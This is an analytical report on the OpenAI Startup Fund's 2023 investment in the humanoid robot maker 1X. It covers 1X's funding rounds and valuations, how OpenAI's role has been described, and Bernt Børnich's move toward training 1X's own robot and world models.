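# OpenAI's investment in 1X, and how Bernt Børnich describes the robot maker's ties to frontier AI labs

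## How OpenAI came to invest in 1X in 2023

1X Technologies is a Norwegian-American maker of humanoid robots. Its main product is NEO, a two-legged robot for private homes. Before NEO, the company offered businesses EVE, a robot with a humanlike upper body on wheels. Bernt Øivind Børnich, an engineer, has led 1X since 2014, when it started in the Norwegian town of Moss as Halodi Robotics. In March 2023, a venture fund named after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, led a $23.5 million investment in 1X, and journalists have called the robot maker "OpenAI-backed" ever since.

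Readers can take that label to mean that OpenAI owns part of 1X, that OpenAI's models run the robots, or even that OpenAI shares the blame if a robot hurts someone. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### From Moss to the security business

Børnich studied robotics and nano-electronics in Oslo, then worked as an engineer at Data Respons, which develops computers built into industrial machines. Segal (2025), in *1X*, a profile for an investor's research arm, traces his wish to build humanoids to age 11. In its summary of a podcast interview, 1X describes him as a child who took kitchen gadgets apart. Pål Løken, an investor who wanted to put money into robotics, approached Børnich, the roboticist Phuong Nguyen and the machinist Jørgen Sundell. They founded the company as Halodi in May 2014, with Børnich as chief executive and Nguyen as chief technology officer.

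Halodi may have planned to build robots for the home from the start. According to Nordic9's *1X Technologies to raise $23.5 million in Series A2 funding round*, the company first set out to build a consumer robot that would help elderly and disabled people live at home for longer, and sold robots to research institutions on the side. Nordic9's account deserves some caution, since it gives 2015 as the founding year while other sources give 2014.

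Halodi's early work was on motors. Many robot arms pair a small, fast motor with a high-ratio gear, which trades speed for force. The gear also multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by the square of the gear ratio, so anyone who bumps into the arm pushes against something much heavier than it looks. Engineers call this reflected inertia. High-ratio gears also add friction, and both effects make the arm harder to control finely. Instead of using these gears, Halodi built Revo1, a low-friction motor with a cable-driven transmission.

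EVE was the first robot to use it. In July 2017, Halodi showed a prototype sorting warehouse products and doing simple kitchen jobs. In January 2019, it showed a two-wheeled version that navigated a warehouse on its own. Much of the training relied on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Besides getting the task done, teleoperation records what the robot's cameras saw and how the operator moved its arms, and a model can learn from the recording to imitate the operator. According to Segal, Halodi used these demonstrations, along with video, to train a base model that it could adjust to particular workplaces.

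Halodi's biggest customer was ADT Commercial, then the business division of the American alarm company ADT. ADT Commercial invested in Halodi in April 2021, and in March 2022 Halodi announced a contract to deliver 140 humanoid robots to it (Halodi Robotics, 2022). Segal puts the cost of making the third version of EVE at about 1 million Norwegian kroner, or roughly $100,000, and the lease at about half that per year. On those figures, a robot had to be on lease for two years to recover its production cost. Halodi also had paid pilots with a packaging firm, a retail technology supplier, a hospital and an organisation for elderly care.

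ADT Commercial was due to start offering the robots to customers in late 2022, but in January 2023 ADT still described them as under development, with a market launch targeted for that year.

EVE was not yet a showcase for modern AI either. In the 2022 announcement, Halodi described a robot that used AI to perform "pre-programmed services". That began to change in April 2022, when Eric Jang joined as vice president of AI after six years in robotics research at Google, where Jang had belonged to the Google Brain group. Jang co-wrote *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Herzog, Toshev and colleagues, 2022), which tackled the practical problem of tying a language model's broad knowledge of the world to what a particular robot can physically do. Announcing the move in *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2022), Jang predicted that every successful technology company would use its own data to build some variant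 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any task a person can.

When Jang joined, Halodi had about 40 people in Norway, two in Texas and only Jang in California, according to *Leaving 1X* (2026), which Jang wrote on departing four years later. Jang worked from a garage with the first new hire. According to Segal, however, Halodi had opened an office in Oakland by 2021.

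Jang's background matters because foundation models had by then come to dominate AI research. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data, in an expensive run called pretraining, and then adapts to many tasks through smaller runs called fine-tuning. OpenAI, for instance, pretrained GPT-3 on a vast body of text, then fine-tuned a version of it on computer code to make Codex, a tool that suggests code to programmers. A robot maker that wants to use this method soon runs short of data, because the web has no store of recorded robot movements comparable to its text, and teleoperation is one of the few ways to produce them.

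Nguyen left in February 2023. The following month Halodi renamed itself 1X Technologies. Silicon Canals put its staff at just over 60 people.

### Why OpenAI came back to robots

The same shortage had driven OpenAI out of robotics. Its robotics team was best known for a five-fingered robotic hand that could unscramble a Rubik's Cube, shown in October 2019. The AI model behind the hand had trained for the equivalent of 13,000 years, but its best version succeeded only about 20% to 60% of the time. OpenAI decided to end its robotics work in October 2020. Some accounts date the closure to 2021 because the public learned of it that July, when co-founder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast.

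According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, Zaremba attributed the decision to a lack of data. He said OpenAI could make huge progress where it had plenty of data, but it didn't have enough in robotics. The team had hoped to go far with data that its systems generated through trial and error, but Zaremba had come to think that pretraining gave models "IQ points" a hundred times more efficiently. He still believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued with it, but OpenAI's goal was AGI. A spokesperson said that other methods, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, were bringing faster progress.

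OpenAI invested in 1X in March 2023, about two and a half years after deciding to stop its own robotics research. It explained little in public beyond a short statement about the future of work. A plausible inference is that OpenAI invested because 1X was putting robots into real workplaces and gathering data from them, which Zaremba had found OpenAI badly placed to do, and because a stake let OpenAI stay involved in robotics at someone else's expense. Nothing in the announcement of the deal gave OpenAI a right to 1X's data, though.

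OpenAI also had a motive unrelated to robots, which would apply to a maker of legal software as much as to 1X. Clark's *OpenAI Dangles Perks and Early Access to Win Investments in AI Startups* described a strategy that could tie a generation of startups to OpenAI's models and to the cloud services of Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer.

OpenAI later returned to robotics directly, rebuilding a robotics team in 2024. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the company moved those researchers into its general teams in November 2026 because its general-purpose models had proved able to control robots.

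### Whose money it was

The OpenAI Startup Fund, whose legal name OODA Loop gives as OpenAI Startup Fund I LP, invested in 1X. OpenAI launched the fund in 2021 to back young AI companies. In 2022, on a web page titled *Investing in startups with big ideas about AI*, OpenAI said that the fund had $100 million, that its investors were Microsoft and other OpenAI partners, and that members of OpenAI's leadership and technical staff helped manage it. By May 2023, commitments had reached $175 million. OpenAI itself put no money into the fund, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV.

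Control of the fund was also unusual. In a venture fund, the limited partners supply most of the money but have little say, while a general partner controls the fund and chooses its investments. Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) reported that neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit owned the fund. Its legal owner was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had also raised the money and made the investment decisions. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the easiest way to start quickly. It called the arrangement temporary and said he had no financial interest in the fund. Axios saw a risk in the arrangement, because OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman for a few days in November 2023 and outsiders could not tell whether he would have kept the fund if the dismissal had stood.

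Sam Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund ended in the spring of 2024. Control passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021, according to a 29 March filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Reuters, 2024, *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*).

In March 2023, Microsoft and other outside partners supplied the money, OpenAI's chief operating officer Brad Lightcap managed the fund, and Altman legally controlled it. "OpenAI invested in 1X" fairly describes who chose the company and whose name stood behind the choice, but it is wrong about the money and ownership. The fund owned the shares, and any profit would go mainly to its outside investors. The phrase could become literally true of later deals. Everything Startups' *OpenAI Startup Fund* relays reports from August 2026 of a second fund, of $400 million, with OpenAI as its only investor.

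### The announcement of 23 March 2023

1X itself helped start the confusion between OpenAI and the OpenAI Startup Fund. In its announcement, 1X (2023) named "OpenAI" in the headline as the round's leader and listed "OpenAI" first among the key participants, although the text below correctly named the fund.

The round was a Series A2, an extension of a young company's first large fundraising. Other investors included the American investment firm Tiger Global and the Norwegian investors Sandwater, Alliance Ventures and Skagerak Capital. Thursday Ventures, Type One and Trevor Blackwell also took part. 1X did not disclose how much each investor put in, so the size of the OpenAI fund's stake is unknown. 1X planned to spend the money on developing NEO and on making more EVEs in Norway and North America.

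Lightcap praised 1X for "augmenting labor through the use of safe, advanced technologies in robotics". Børnich said 1X was thrilled to have OpenAI lead the round "because we're aligned in our missions", which he described as thoughtfully bringing new technology into people's daily lives. He also argued, as he would after the relationship ended, that robots meant to work in the human world "need to experience our world", and said EVE's commercial deployment was giving 1X that experience. The claim that this deployment had reached an "unprecedented" scale is hard to reconcile with ADT's description, two months earlier, of a robot still in development.

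Below the headline, 1X wrote that it was "partnering with OpenAI" to step up work on NEO. It did not mention a shared model, exclusive rights for either side or a board seat for OpenAI. Companies do not always publish such terms, so their absence proves little by itself, but it is more significant when compared with the earlier ADT deal. Bresingham of ADT Commercial told Security Systems News, in *ADT Commercial introduces humanoid robotics to security industry*, that in exchange for its time and money ADT would be the only company able to offer the security robot. Neither 1X nor OpenAI described similar terms for their partnership.

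### A partnership in 2022?

Some reports describe the relationship as older than the 2023 investment and more technical. In January 2024, The Decoder's article on 1X's next funding round, *1x Robotics raises $100 million to launch general-purpose robot*, stated without giving a source that 1X had partnered with OpenAI in 2022. It said 1X had also begun to integrate AI models into its robots so that they could understand natural language and learn on the job.

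Other sources do not support a collaboration between OpenAI and 1X in 2022. Segal's history of the company covers that year in detail, including Jang's arrival, a new Nvidia computer inside the robots and a place in Nvidia's programme for startups, but OpenAI first appears in March 2023. 1X's announcement that month did not mention an existing collaboration either, though it would have been the natural place to do so. The Decoder most likely confused two events, 1X's turn to modern AI in 2022 and OpenAI's investment in 2023.

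Tech.eu's *Norway's 1X raises $23.5 million in OpenAi-led round* noted that, at the time of the round, 1X's website listed Nvidia, OpenAI, Tiger Global and ADT Commercial as its four partners. Tiger Global is an investment firm with no robot technology to share, so 1X was plainly using "partner" for investors too.

We have found no interview, in English or Norwegian, in which Børnich says when work with OpenAI began, though the Norwegian press may have published one. Informal contact in 2022 is likely, since investors and founders usually talk for months before a deal closes. A technical partnership is a much bigger claim, and the only evidence for it so far is one unsourced sentence.

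### How the press took it

Much of the coverage speculated about ChatGPT in a robot body. Nordot carried an article suggesting that NEO could have a form of intelligence never before seen in such a machine. Landymore, in *Oh God… OpenAI Is Working on a Humanoid Robot*, acknowledged that details of the collaboration were hard to find, but thought 1X was presenting its robot as the perfect vessel for OpenAI's language models.

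*Altman vs. Musk* (Meyer, 2023), published a few days after the round, quoted a tweet in which Jang had likened 1X's work to OpenAI's. Jang wrote that OpenAI was building systems to manipulate digital information, while "we are building a general-purpose A.I." for the physical kind. The comparison presented 1X as building its own AI in parallel with OpenAI.

Meyer was more interested in Tesla. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and later fell out with him, had been promising a humanoid robot called Optimus since 2021, and the OpenAI fund was now backing a possible rival. Meyer called the competition only potential, partly because Musk often falls behind on his promises, and noted that 1X's technology was already in use. Hege Nikolaisen, a 1X spokesperson, saw "no explicit rivalry right now" because the two companies were starting in different markets, but expected one in the long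 run.

Landymore also objected to Lightcap and Børnich's talk of "augmenting" labour, which sounded to Landymore like a thinly veiled plan to have robots take people's jobs. Arne Tonning of Alliance Ventures, an investor, argued in the announcement that ageing populations would cause a shortage of workers, which androids could help to relieve. Halodi had said in 2022 that its robots would take over dirty, dangerous and dull tasks and free employees for more valuable ones. But ADT wanted EVE for night patrols, which are a security guard's job, and a robot doing them would replace a guard unless the employer could not find one. Neither 1X nor its investors offered any figures on whether robots more often filled vacancies or replaced workers.

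## Larger funding rounds from 2024 to 2026, and OpenAI's other robotics investments

In January 2024, ten months after the OpenAI fund's investment, 1X announced a $100 million Series B, more than four times the size of the earlier round. EQT Ventures, the venture arm of the Swedish investment firm EQT, led the new round, according to Tech.eu's *1X to scale android production following $100M funding round*. 1X named Samsung NEXT, Skagerak Capital and the Nistad group as the other key participants in its statement *Series B* (2024).

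Børnich said the next milestone would be "scaling our data collection strategy for Embodied AI" (AI that acts through a body) and offering NEO to consumers. The two aims support each other, because robots working in homes can supply the training data that 1X lacks. Most of the money was for NEO, and some was to support the businesses already using EVE.

1X may not have received all of the $100 million, because the round included a secondary transaction, in which investors buy shares from existing holders and the company receives nothing. The sale let staff cash in stock options, and Børnich told Tech.eu it was the first payout 1X had been able to offer them. 1X counted Sandwater's purchase in this sale as the third-largest contribution to the round, which suggests that the $100 million includes the sale. 1X did not publish how much of the total went to the company and how much to existing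 shareholders.

### Did OpenAI's fund take part?

OpenAI probably did not invest in 1X's 2024 round. 1X mentioned OpenAI only as a leader of the 2023 round. It had put OpenAI's name in a headline the year before and had good reason to advertise a second investment. A small contribution from OpenAI's fund could still have gone unmentioned, because 1X's list of participants was incomplete and left out even Sandwater.

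Two later company profiles, Sacra's *1X Technologies* and Komo's *How much has 1X Technologies raised?*, do place the OpenAI Startup Fund in the Series B. Both also list Tiger Global, another investor from 2023, so they may have carried names over from the earlier round. Komo is unreliable on this round because it lists the Hayward factory among the things the Series B paid for, though 1X set that factory up two years later. Sifted's *1X humanoid robot launch*, from October 2025, attributes the 2024 funding to EQT Ventures and Samsung and lists OpenAI among "previous backers".

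Tech.eu also wrote that 1X and OpenAI announced a partnership in 2022, as The Decoder did in its article on the Series B. Neither outlet pointed to an announcement, and they may have used the same press material. Tech.eu's claim that 1X had 250 androids deployed as night guards is also doubtful, since Halodi's contract with ADT Commercial was for 140.

Komo puts 1X's value after the 2023 round at $210 million. If that is right, the full $23.5 million bought about 11% of the company, split between OpenAI's fund and at least four other investors. Each later issue of new shares would have reduced the fund's percentage unless it bought more. On these figures, OpenAI's fund owns less than a tenth of 1X.

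### The billion-dollar target

In September 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that 1X was trying to raise as much as $1 billion. Børnich was aiming for a valuation of at least $10 billion, more than 12 times the company's value in "a January financing". Dividing $10 billion by 12 gives about $830 million, which fits the $820 million that several later sources report, though they disagree about which January the financing took place.

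Stock Analysis' *1X Stock*, like Sacra and Komo, assumes the $820 million dates from January 2024, when the Series B took place. A Chinese article, 凤凰网's *豪掷400亿元！孙正义惨亏割肉后，又“接盘”机器人了* (2026), dates it to January 2025, which would imply a round that 1X never announced. Most readers would also take "January" in a September 2025 story to mean January 2025.

The three profiles may not be independent evidence. According to OODA Loop, 1X declined to disclose its valuation at the Series B, so all three may have inferred the date from The Information's story. Nasdaq Private Market, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists no 1X funding round after January 2024, but it could easily have missed an unannounced one.

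An earlier negotiation is also slight evidence against dating the $820 million valuation to 2024. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, had discussed buying 1X shares before the Series B, as The Information reported at the time. Inside Telecom's *Avis* put the investment at $75 million to $100 million, at a valuation of just over 5 billion Norwegian kroner, or about $460 million. OpenAI's fund had only recently invested, which puts the talks in 2023. 1X's valuation would have had to rise by more than three quarters in under a year to reach $820 million in the Series B. That can happen to a fashionable startup, but it seems somewhat more likely that the figure came from an unannounced financing in January 2025.

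1X or its shareholders received money outside the announced rounds. Nordic Financials' *Strategic Investment in Humanoid Robotics Company 1X Technologies* (2025) discloses a Norwegian firm's stake that cost about 10.5 million kroner, roughly $1 million.

1X raised less than half of the billion it sought, according to two people with knowledge of the matter cited in Zhidongxi's *孙正义，盯上了人形机器人公司1X* (2026). 1X has not announced the amount or a list of investors.

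In August 2026, The Information's *SoftBank in Talks to Buy Majority Stake in Humanoid Maker 1X* reported that SoftBank had returned, this time to negotiate for control of the company at a valuation of about $6 billion. 凤凰网 notes that this is below 1X's valuation when it last sold shares. SoftBank declined to comment, and Reuters could not confirm the talks. As of 2 December, Stock Analysis's collected news on 1X included no report of a completed deal.

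The same page gives an even lower valuation of $3.85 billion, implied by trading on Clarity, a marketplace where wealthy investors buy shares in private companies, after the share price fell 46% over the year. Such trades can be few and small, and they often involve ordinary shares without the protections that venture investors negotiate, so the valuation is a rough indication of sentiment rather than a price for the whole company.

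| Date | Event | Amount | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Series A2 | $23.5 million | $210 million, per Komo | 1X announced the amount, not the valuation |
| January 2024 | Series B | $100 million, probably including sales of existing shares | Undisclosed; some profiles give $820 million | 1X announced the amount, not the valuation |
| July 2025 | Nordic Financials' investment | About 10.5 million kroner | Unknown | The investor announced it |
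| Autumn 2025 | Attempt to raise up to $1 billion | Less than half the target | At least $10 billion sought | Unnamed people told The Information |
| August 2026 | SoftBank's talks to buy a majority | No deal known | About $6 billion | Unnamed people told The Information |
| December 2026 | Trading in existing shares | Unknown | $3.85 billion | Stock Analysis' figure, from Clarity's prices |

### What the money is for

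1X has to pay for its robots well before it receives most of the money from customers. It began taking orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, and received 10,000 in five days (Koetsier, *1X Kicks Off Full-Scale Production of Humanoid Robot Neo*). Those orders would bring in $200 million if every customer bought a robot, but each required a deposit of only $200 (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*), so they brought in about $2 million. A customer who rents would take 40 months to pay the purchase price, and 1X would have to finance the robot in the meantime.

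It would also have to finance the factories. At the end of April 2026, 1X opened one in Hayward, California, that covers 58,000 square feet (Oitzman, 2026, *1X begins production of NEO humanoids in California facility*). 1X's *NEO Factory* says the company set it up in three months and hired more than 200 people after receiving its final permits in January. 1X makes nearly all of NEO's parts itself, down to the copper coils in the motors. This gives it control over the design and less exposure to foreign suppliers, but it requires machinery and staff that a company assembling bought-in parts wouldn't need. Børnich now calls humanoids "a manufacturing problem" and not a robotics problem.

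1X says it can make up to 10,000 NEOs a year. With a second site in San Carlos and more automation, it hopes to approach an annual rate of 100,000 by the end of 2027. In the autumn of 2026, Børnich said 1X planned to ship about 50,000 robots in 2027, according to a news summary on Stock Analysis. Even 10,000 a year is ambitious for this industry. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* notes that most makers of humanoids still count their output in hundreds, and that Tesla had discussed making only a few hundred Optimus robots in 2026.

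Deliveries are far behind these numbers. In January 2026, 1X promised priority delivery that year to buyers who paid the full $20,000. No consumer had received a NEO by late August, according to Zhidongxi. On 2 December, Stock Analysis still described the first customer deliveries as planned for 2026.

In December 2025, 1X and EQT announced an agreement to make up to 10,000 NEOs available between 2026 and 2030 to the more than 300 companies in which EQT has invested. Pilots were to begin in the United States in 2026. The agreement was to "facilitate" a rollout, which is a weaker commitment than an order. The full 10,000 would average about 2,000 robots a year, or about 33 per company over the whole period.

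EQT's venture arm led 1X's Series B, so EQT is not an independent customer either. It gains as an investor if the businesses it owns buy from 1X. This relationship makes it easier for 1X to get robots into workplaces, but 10,000 robots sold this way would be weaker evidence of demand than 10,000 sold to unrelated companies. Selling NEO to these businesses would also return 1X to the commercial market it had served with EVE.

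### OpenAI's other bets on robots

The 2023 round that OpenAI's fund led raised less than a fifth of the money from 1X's two announced rounds. According to 凤凰网, 1X was the first hardware company that OpenAI had backed. In February 2024, a month after the Series B, OpenAI also joined a $675 million round for Figure, a Californian competitor of 1X, and agreed to develop AI models for Figure's humanoids. Later that year, OpenAI backed Physical Intelligence, which trains models meant to control many kinds of robots.

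Both companies have since attracted higher valuations than 1X. Figure said in September 2025 that it had $1 billion in commitments at a $39 billion valuation, as The Information noted. Physical Intelligence was in talks in October 2026 to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to Dina (2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Physical Intelligence makes robot models and has no revenue, but investors were evidently willing to value it more highly than SoftBank was offering to value 1X, which had a factory and 10,000 pre-orders.

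Backing rivals is normal for an investor that holds small stakes. Many startups fail, and one large success can pay for the rest, so an investor that believes in humanoids but cannot tell which maker will win has good reason to buy into several. A frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, can also profit by selling its models to robot makers, whichever of them wins. It can use the same models in its own robot too.

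This is less comfortable for the robot maker, which may have to show its plans to an investor that also funds its competitors. If it builds its product on that investor's model, it also depends on a supplier that could raise prices, serve a rival better or enter the market itself.

OpenAI has considered making humanoid robots itself. It discussed buying 1X in 2025, but the two companies did not reach a deal, according to 凤凰网. In August 2026, Zhidongxi reported that OpenAI was thinking of developing its own humanoid, though another AI device was affecting work on the project. In November 2026, OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into its general teams. It no longer has a separate robotics group, but it still works on controlling robots as one use of its general models. OpenAI has not said whether it is still considering building a humanoid. Even if it is not, a general model that could control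 any manufacturer's robot would compete with the AI that 1X develops for NEO.

SoftBank could bring OpenAI and 1X closer again by buying 1X. It is due to own about 13% of OpenAI, according to 华尔街见闻's *孙正义携60亿美元杀回人形机器人赛道*, so the purchase would give the two companies a large shareholder in common. That might encourage 1X to use OpenAI's models, but it would not combine their technology into one system. The same article found no evidence of a combined system and noted that NEO runs on Redwood, a model 1X developed itself.

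## From OpenAI as a partner to 1X training its own models

In 2023 Børnich welcomed OpenAI as an investor whose mission was "aligned" with 1X's, and he seems to have expected technology from it as well as money. According to notes that Chris posted to a forum for home robot owners, *Meet Bernt Bornich CEO of 1X*, Børnich said in a video interview that 1X was working closely with OpenAI and that NEO would use OpenAI's vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. The notes are undated but describe 1X's plans for 2024, so the interview probably took place around the start of that year. Børnich and Altman were discussing AI with a body as early as 2021, according to the same notes.

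This is weak evidence, because a fan paraphrasing from memory or notes could easily mistake an idea under discussion for a settled plan. 1X's main technical posts on NEO from 2025 and 2026 do not mention an OpenAI component. By then Børnich was explaining in interviews why 1X built its own AI.

### The case against internet data

In an interview from 13 June 2025, summarised in TBPN's *1X Technologies CEO on deploying 100 NEO humanoid robots into homes* (2025), Børnich argued that a robot has to learn from what it planned, what it did and what happened as a result, which static text, images and video cannot provide. He wanted to put NEO into homes while it still failed perhaps half its tasks, then let it learn from its successes and mistakes. He saw teleoperation and simulation only as ways to get started.

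He made the same argument at greater length two months later, in Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep188 humanoid robots home transcript* (2025). A person who picks up a cup has a goal, expects a certain result, knows which movement they made, and sees what happens. A YouTube video of the same person shows only what a bystander would see. "You don't know which actions they took," Børnich said, or what they were trying to achieve.

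When the hosts asked why 1X did not partner with one of the big AI and cloud companies, Børnich replied that "we're not doing the same thing". In his view, "intelligence does not begin with language" but with seeing and feeling the world over time. He expected models that start with that experience and add text later to beat models that start with text.

Børnich said he had no rigorous proof that intelligence needs a body, only strong evidence that a body makes the engineering easier. A lab with far more money and computing power might therefore still succeed without one.

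His best evidence came from EVE. In 2022 and 2023, he said, the robots stopped improving at a job after about 20 to 40 hours of data, with moving the same cup all day at the low end and guarding a building at the high end. 1X had seen no such ceiling in homes. This supports collecting varied data, but it does not show that 1X should train the model itself, since an outside lab could train its model on the same home data.

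Børnich also estimated that 10,000 robots recording for most of the day would gather more each day than the useful, non-duplicate video people upload to YouTube. At 16 hours each, the robots would record 160,000 hours a day. Whether that exceeds YouTube's daily total depends on how much of the uploaded video he counts as useful. No NEO was in a customer's home by late August 2026, so most of this data has yet to be collected.

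### Redwood, and the unnamed language model

Three days before the TBPN interview, 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) introduced the model meant to control NEO at home. Redwood has 160 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It is tiny compared with most language models, so it can run on the robot's own computer, where it updates its commands about five times a second.

When someone asks NEO to fetch a bottle, a language model that handles speech directly works out from the conversation what the person wants. A second program converts that goal into a list of numbers. Both run outside the robot. Redwood combines the numbers with camera images and with position and force readings from each joint. It then produces movements through diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step. Redwood controls the arms, hands, pelvis and walking together, so NEO can lean or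 brace itself while it reaches.

1X trained Redwood on teleoperated and autonomous episodes from EVE and NEO, some recorded in employees' homes. 1X also trained it to estimate where the robot's hands and the relevant objects were in the image. Failed attempts could be used to train this skill, but Redwood learned how to move only from successful ones.

1X has not said who made the language model that interprets speech for NEO, and its product page describes it only as a "built-in" large language model. OpenAI could therefore be supplying the model NEO uses for conversation while 1X supplies the one that controls its movement, but this is unconfirmed. Redwood also contains pretrained vision and language components, whose makers 1X has not named either. In 2025, then, 1X was training the robot's control system in-house, but not necessarily every model that fed into it.

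### The January 2026 world model

A world model predicts what will happen next, here as video. 1X's first world model predicted what a robot would see if it made a planned movement, which let engineers compare versions of the control software without trying each on a real robot. In January 2026, 1X announced a world model that NEO could use to choose its movements.

Redwood is a vision-language-action model. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* explains that these start from a model trained on images and text, while the newer world-action models start from one trained on video. In its technical post, 1X (2026) argued for video, saying that a vision-language model learns what things are but little about how they move, so developers need tens of thousands of hours of expensive robot data to teach it tasks that people find simple.

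1X started from a video model that had already been trained on web-scale video. The model has 14 billion parameters, almost 90 times as many as Redwood. 1X trained it further on 900 hours of first-person video, then on 70 hours of robot data to teach it NEO's appearance and range of movement. About 98.5% of the robot data showed NEO picking things up and putting them down.

A second model, called an inverse dynamics model, works out which movements would take NEO from one video frame to a later one. 1X trained it on 400 hours of robot recordings, including random movements. This partly answers Børnich's objection from August, because the second model can fill in the actions that video leaves out, though it cannot recover what the person in an internet video felt or intended.

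One of 1X's test tasks was to pull a tissue from a box, which the system handles as follows:

1. The user gives the instruction, and the system sends it to a server with the current image from NEO's camera.
2. The video model takes 11 seconds, using several processors, to generate a five-second video of NEO pulling out the tissue.
3. The inverse dynamics model compares frames eight apart and takes another second to turn the video into movements.
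4. NEO carries out the movements.

The user waits about 12 seconds for five seconds of action. The January system also did not replan, so it could not respond if someone moved the box. Sometimes the video showed NEO picking up the whole box instead of a tissue. The robot almost always failed when 1X ran visibly bad videos like this on it.

NEO succeeded at the tissue task 30% of the time with one generated video and 45% of the time when 1X generated eight and used the best. 1X did not give the number of attempts. If it was the same in both cases, the smallest number that fits both rates is 20. That would mean six successes against nine, a difference that chance could easily produce.

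1X also tested NEO on other tasks, with 30 attempts at each. NEO had trouble pouring cereal and drawing a smiley face. It could scrub a dish at least occasionally, but only with the version trained on both the first-person video and more detailed captions. 1X did not run these comparisons blind. It also reported that NEO sometimes reached too far or not far enough even when the generated video looked right, because the video model was trained on single-camera footage and estimated depth poorly.

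These results fall far short of the claims in the press release, in which Børnich said the update marked the start of NEO's ability to teach itself "to master nearly anything". 1X also promised that NEO could turn "any prompt" into action. In its technical post, 1X defended the results more modestly, arguing that if NEO succeeds at least occasionally across many tasks, it can practise them and learn from the results, as Børnich had proposed the previous June.

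Eric Jang, who had led 1X's AI work since 2022, left soon after the announcement. Jang called leaving a hard decision and praised the world model as a realistic step towards a working product. But Jang also thought several new AI tools were now as surprisingly powerful as video models had been, and wanted a few months to study them before choosing what to do next. Jang's plans included rebuilding published AI systems, reading about experiments at frontier labs and visiting robotics companies in China. Jang did not mention a disagreement over OpenAI or training models in-house.

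### "Robotics is not a fine-tuning problem"

In January, 1X had adapted an existing video model whose maker it did not name. On 4 June 2026 it announced the World Model Lab, a research group that would pretrain such models from scratch. The lab's founding thesis was that "robotics is not a fine-tuning problem". Sam Sinha, who had worked on image and video generation at Luma AI, would lead it. Børnich said in the announcement (1X, 2026) that "to reach full autonomy fastest you must own the entire stack", including video model pretraining.

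The technical argument is that it matters when each kind of data enters training. If almost all the early data is ordinary web video, 70 hours of robot data at the end may teach the model what NEO looks like without correcting how it represents depth or contact. The lab therefore plans to mix web video, first-person human video, simulation, teleoperation and NEO's own recordings from the start.

1X's trouble with depth in January fits this explanation. A company that controls pretraining could include footage from two cameras, or depth measurements, from the start. But the announcement did not include a test of the thesis, which would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with the robot data mixed in early and the other with it added at the end.

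There is also evidence that adapting an existing model works well. Pai, Achenbach and colleagues built a robot control system called mimic-video on a pretrained video model, and report that it needed about a tenth as much robot data as a comparable vision-language-action model. This result supports 1X's move to video but weakens the case for also pretraining its own video model.

1X has not published a budget for the lab. As a rough illustration, running 1,000 AI chips for three months at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour would cost about $5.4 million, and running 10,000 would cost $54 million. The lab would need more than one run, as well as researchers and a lot of prepared video. 1X could probably afford some runs of this size, but it raised less than half of the $1 billion it sought and has factories to pay for. It would also have to keep spending as outside models improved,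 whereas a company that adapts those models can switch to a better one.

### A closed model on an open robot

Børnich's position had shifted again by late July, at least in emphasis. In All-In's *The $1/Hour Worker* (2026), he said 1X was set apart by being "all in on pre training our own models" on internet video, whereas a year earlier he had stressed what such video lacked.

He reconciled the two by describing what he called a catch-22. Robots need a lot of data before they are useful, but they can gather it only if people already find them useful enough to pay for. Internet video can supply data before then, and there is vastly more of it than any company could collect with robots. Børnich still expected robot data to replace video eventually, since only robot data includes the robot's own actions and forces.

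For this to work, the robot has to resemble the people in the videos. Børnich said 1X tries to match details like skin's friction and how it gives under pressure. This is his strongest argument for doing everything in-house, because a change to the hand can make human video more or less useful to the model. He said teleoperation had become less useful because operators could not feel what NEO's new hands sensed. 1X was increasingly collecting data from people who wore the robot's sensors while they worked.

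In the same interview, Børnich said 1X planned to open NEO to outside developers. The host, Jason Calacanis, asked whether they could install a model from OpenAI or Anthropic's Claude. "Yeah, 100%," Børnich answered. He believed 1X's own model would be the best, and said that if a company controlling everything from manufacturing to the product could not make the best one, "then we kind of failed". Under this plan, a business could buy a NEO and run OpenAI's model on it, without 1X depending on that model for its own product.

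### Figure's break with OpenAI

In 2024, Figure agreed to develop models with OpenAI, a much closer partnership than 1X had. Figure was then less than two years old and had no commercial product (Fortune, 2024).

Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, ended the agreement in February 2025, saying that Figure had made a breakthrough with AI built entirely in-house. Adcock told TechCrunch that a company could not solve AI for robots at scale without integrating it with the rest of the machine, and that Figure could not outsource its AI any more than it could outsource its hardware. Børnich made almost the same argument in 2026.

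Two rivals reaching the same conclusion is some evidence for it, and Figure had tried the alternative. But 1X and Figure also had a commercial reason to say so, because investors will pay more for a company that owns its AI than for one that builds hardware around someone else's. Figure also didn't start from scratch, since 1X lists Helix, the model Figure introduced after the split, among those that adapt a pretrained vision-language model. By the standard 1X set in June, Figure was still treating robotics as a fine-tuning problem.

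### The case for outside models

In November 2026, OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into its general teams because it believed general-purpose models could already control robots. That is some evidence against Børnich's theory, since he expected models that start from language to fall behind. But controlling a robot at all is easier than doing housework, where the robot has to deal with soft materials, slippery surfaces and people.

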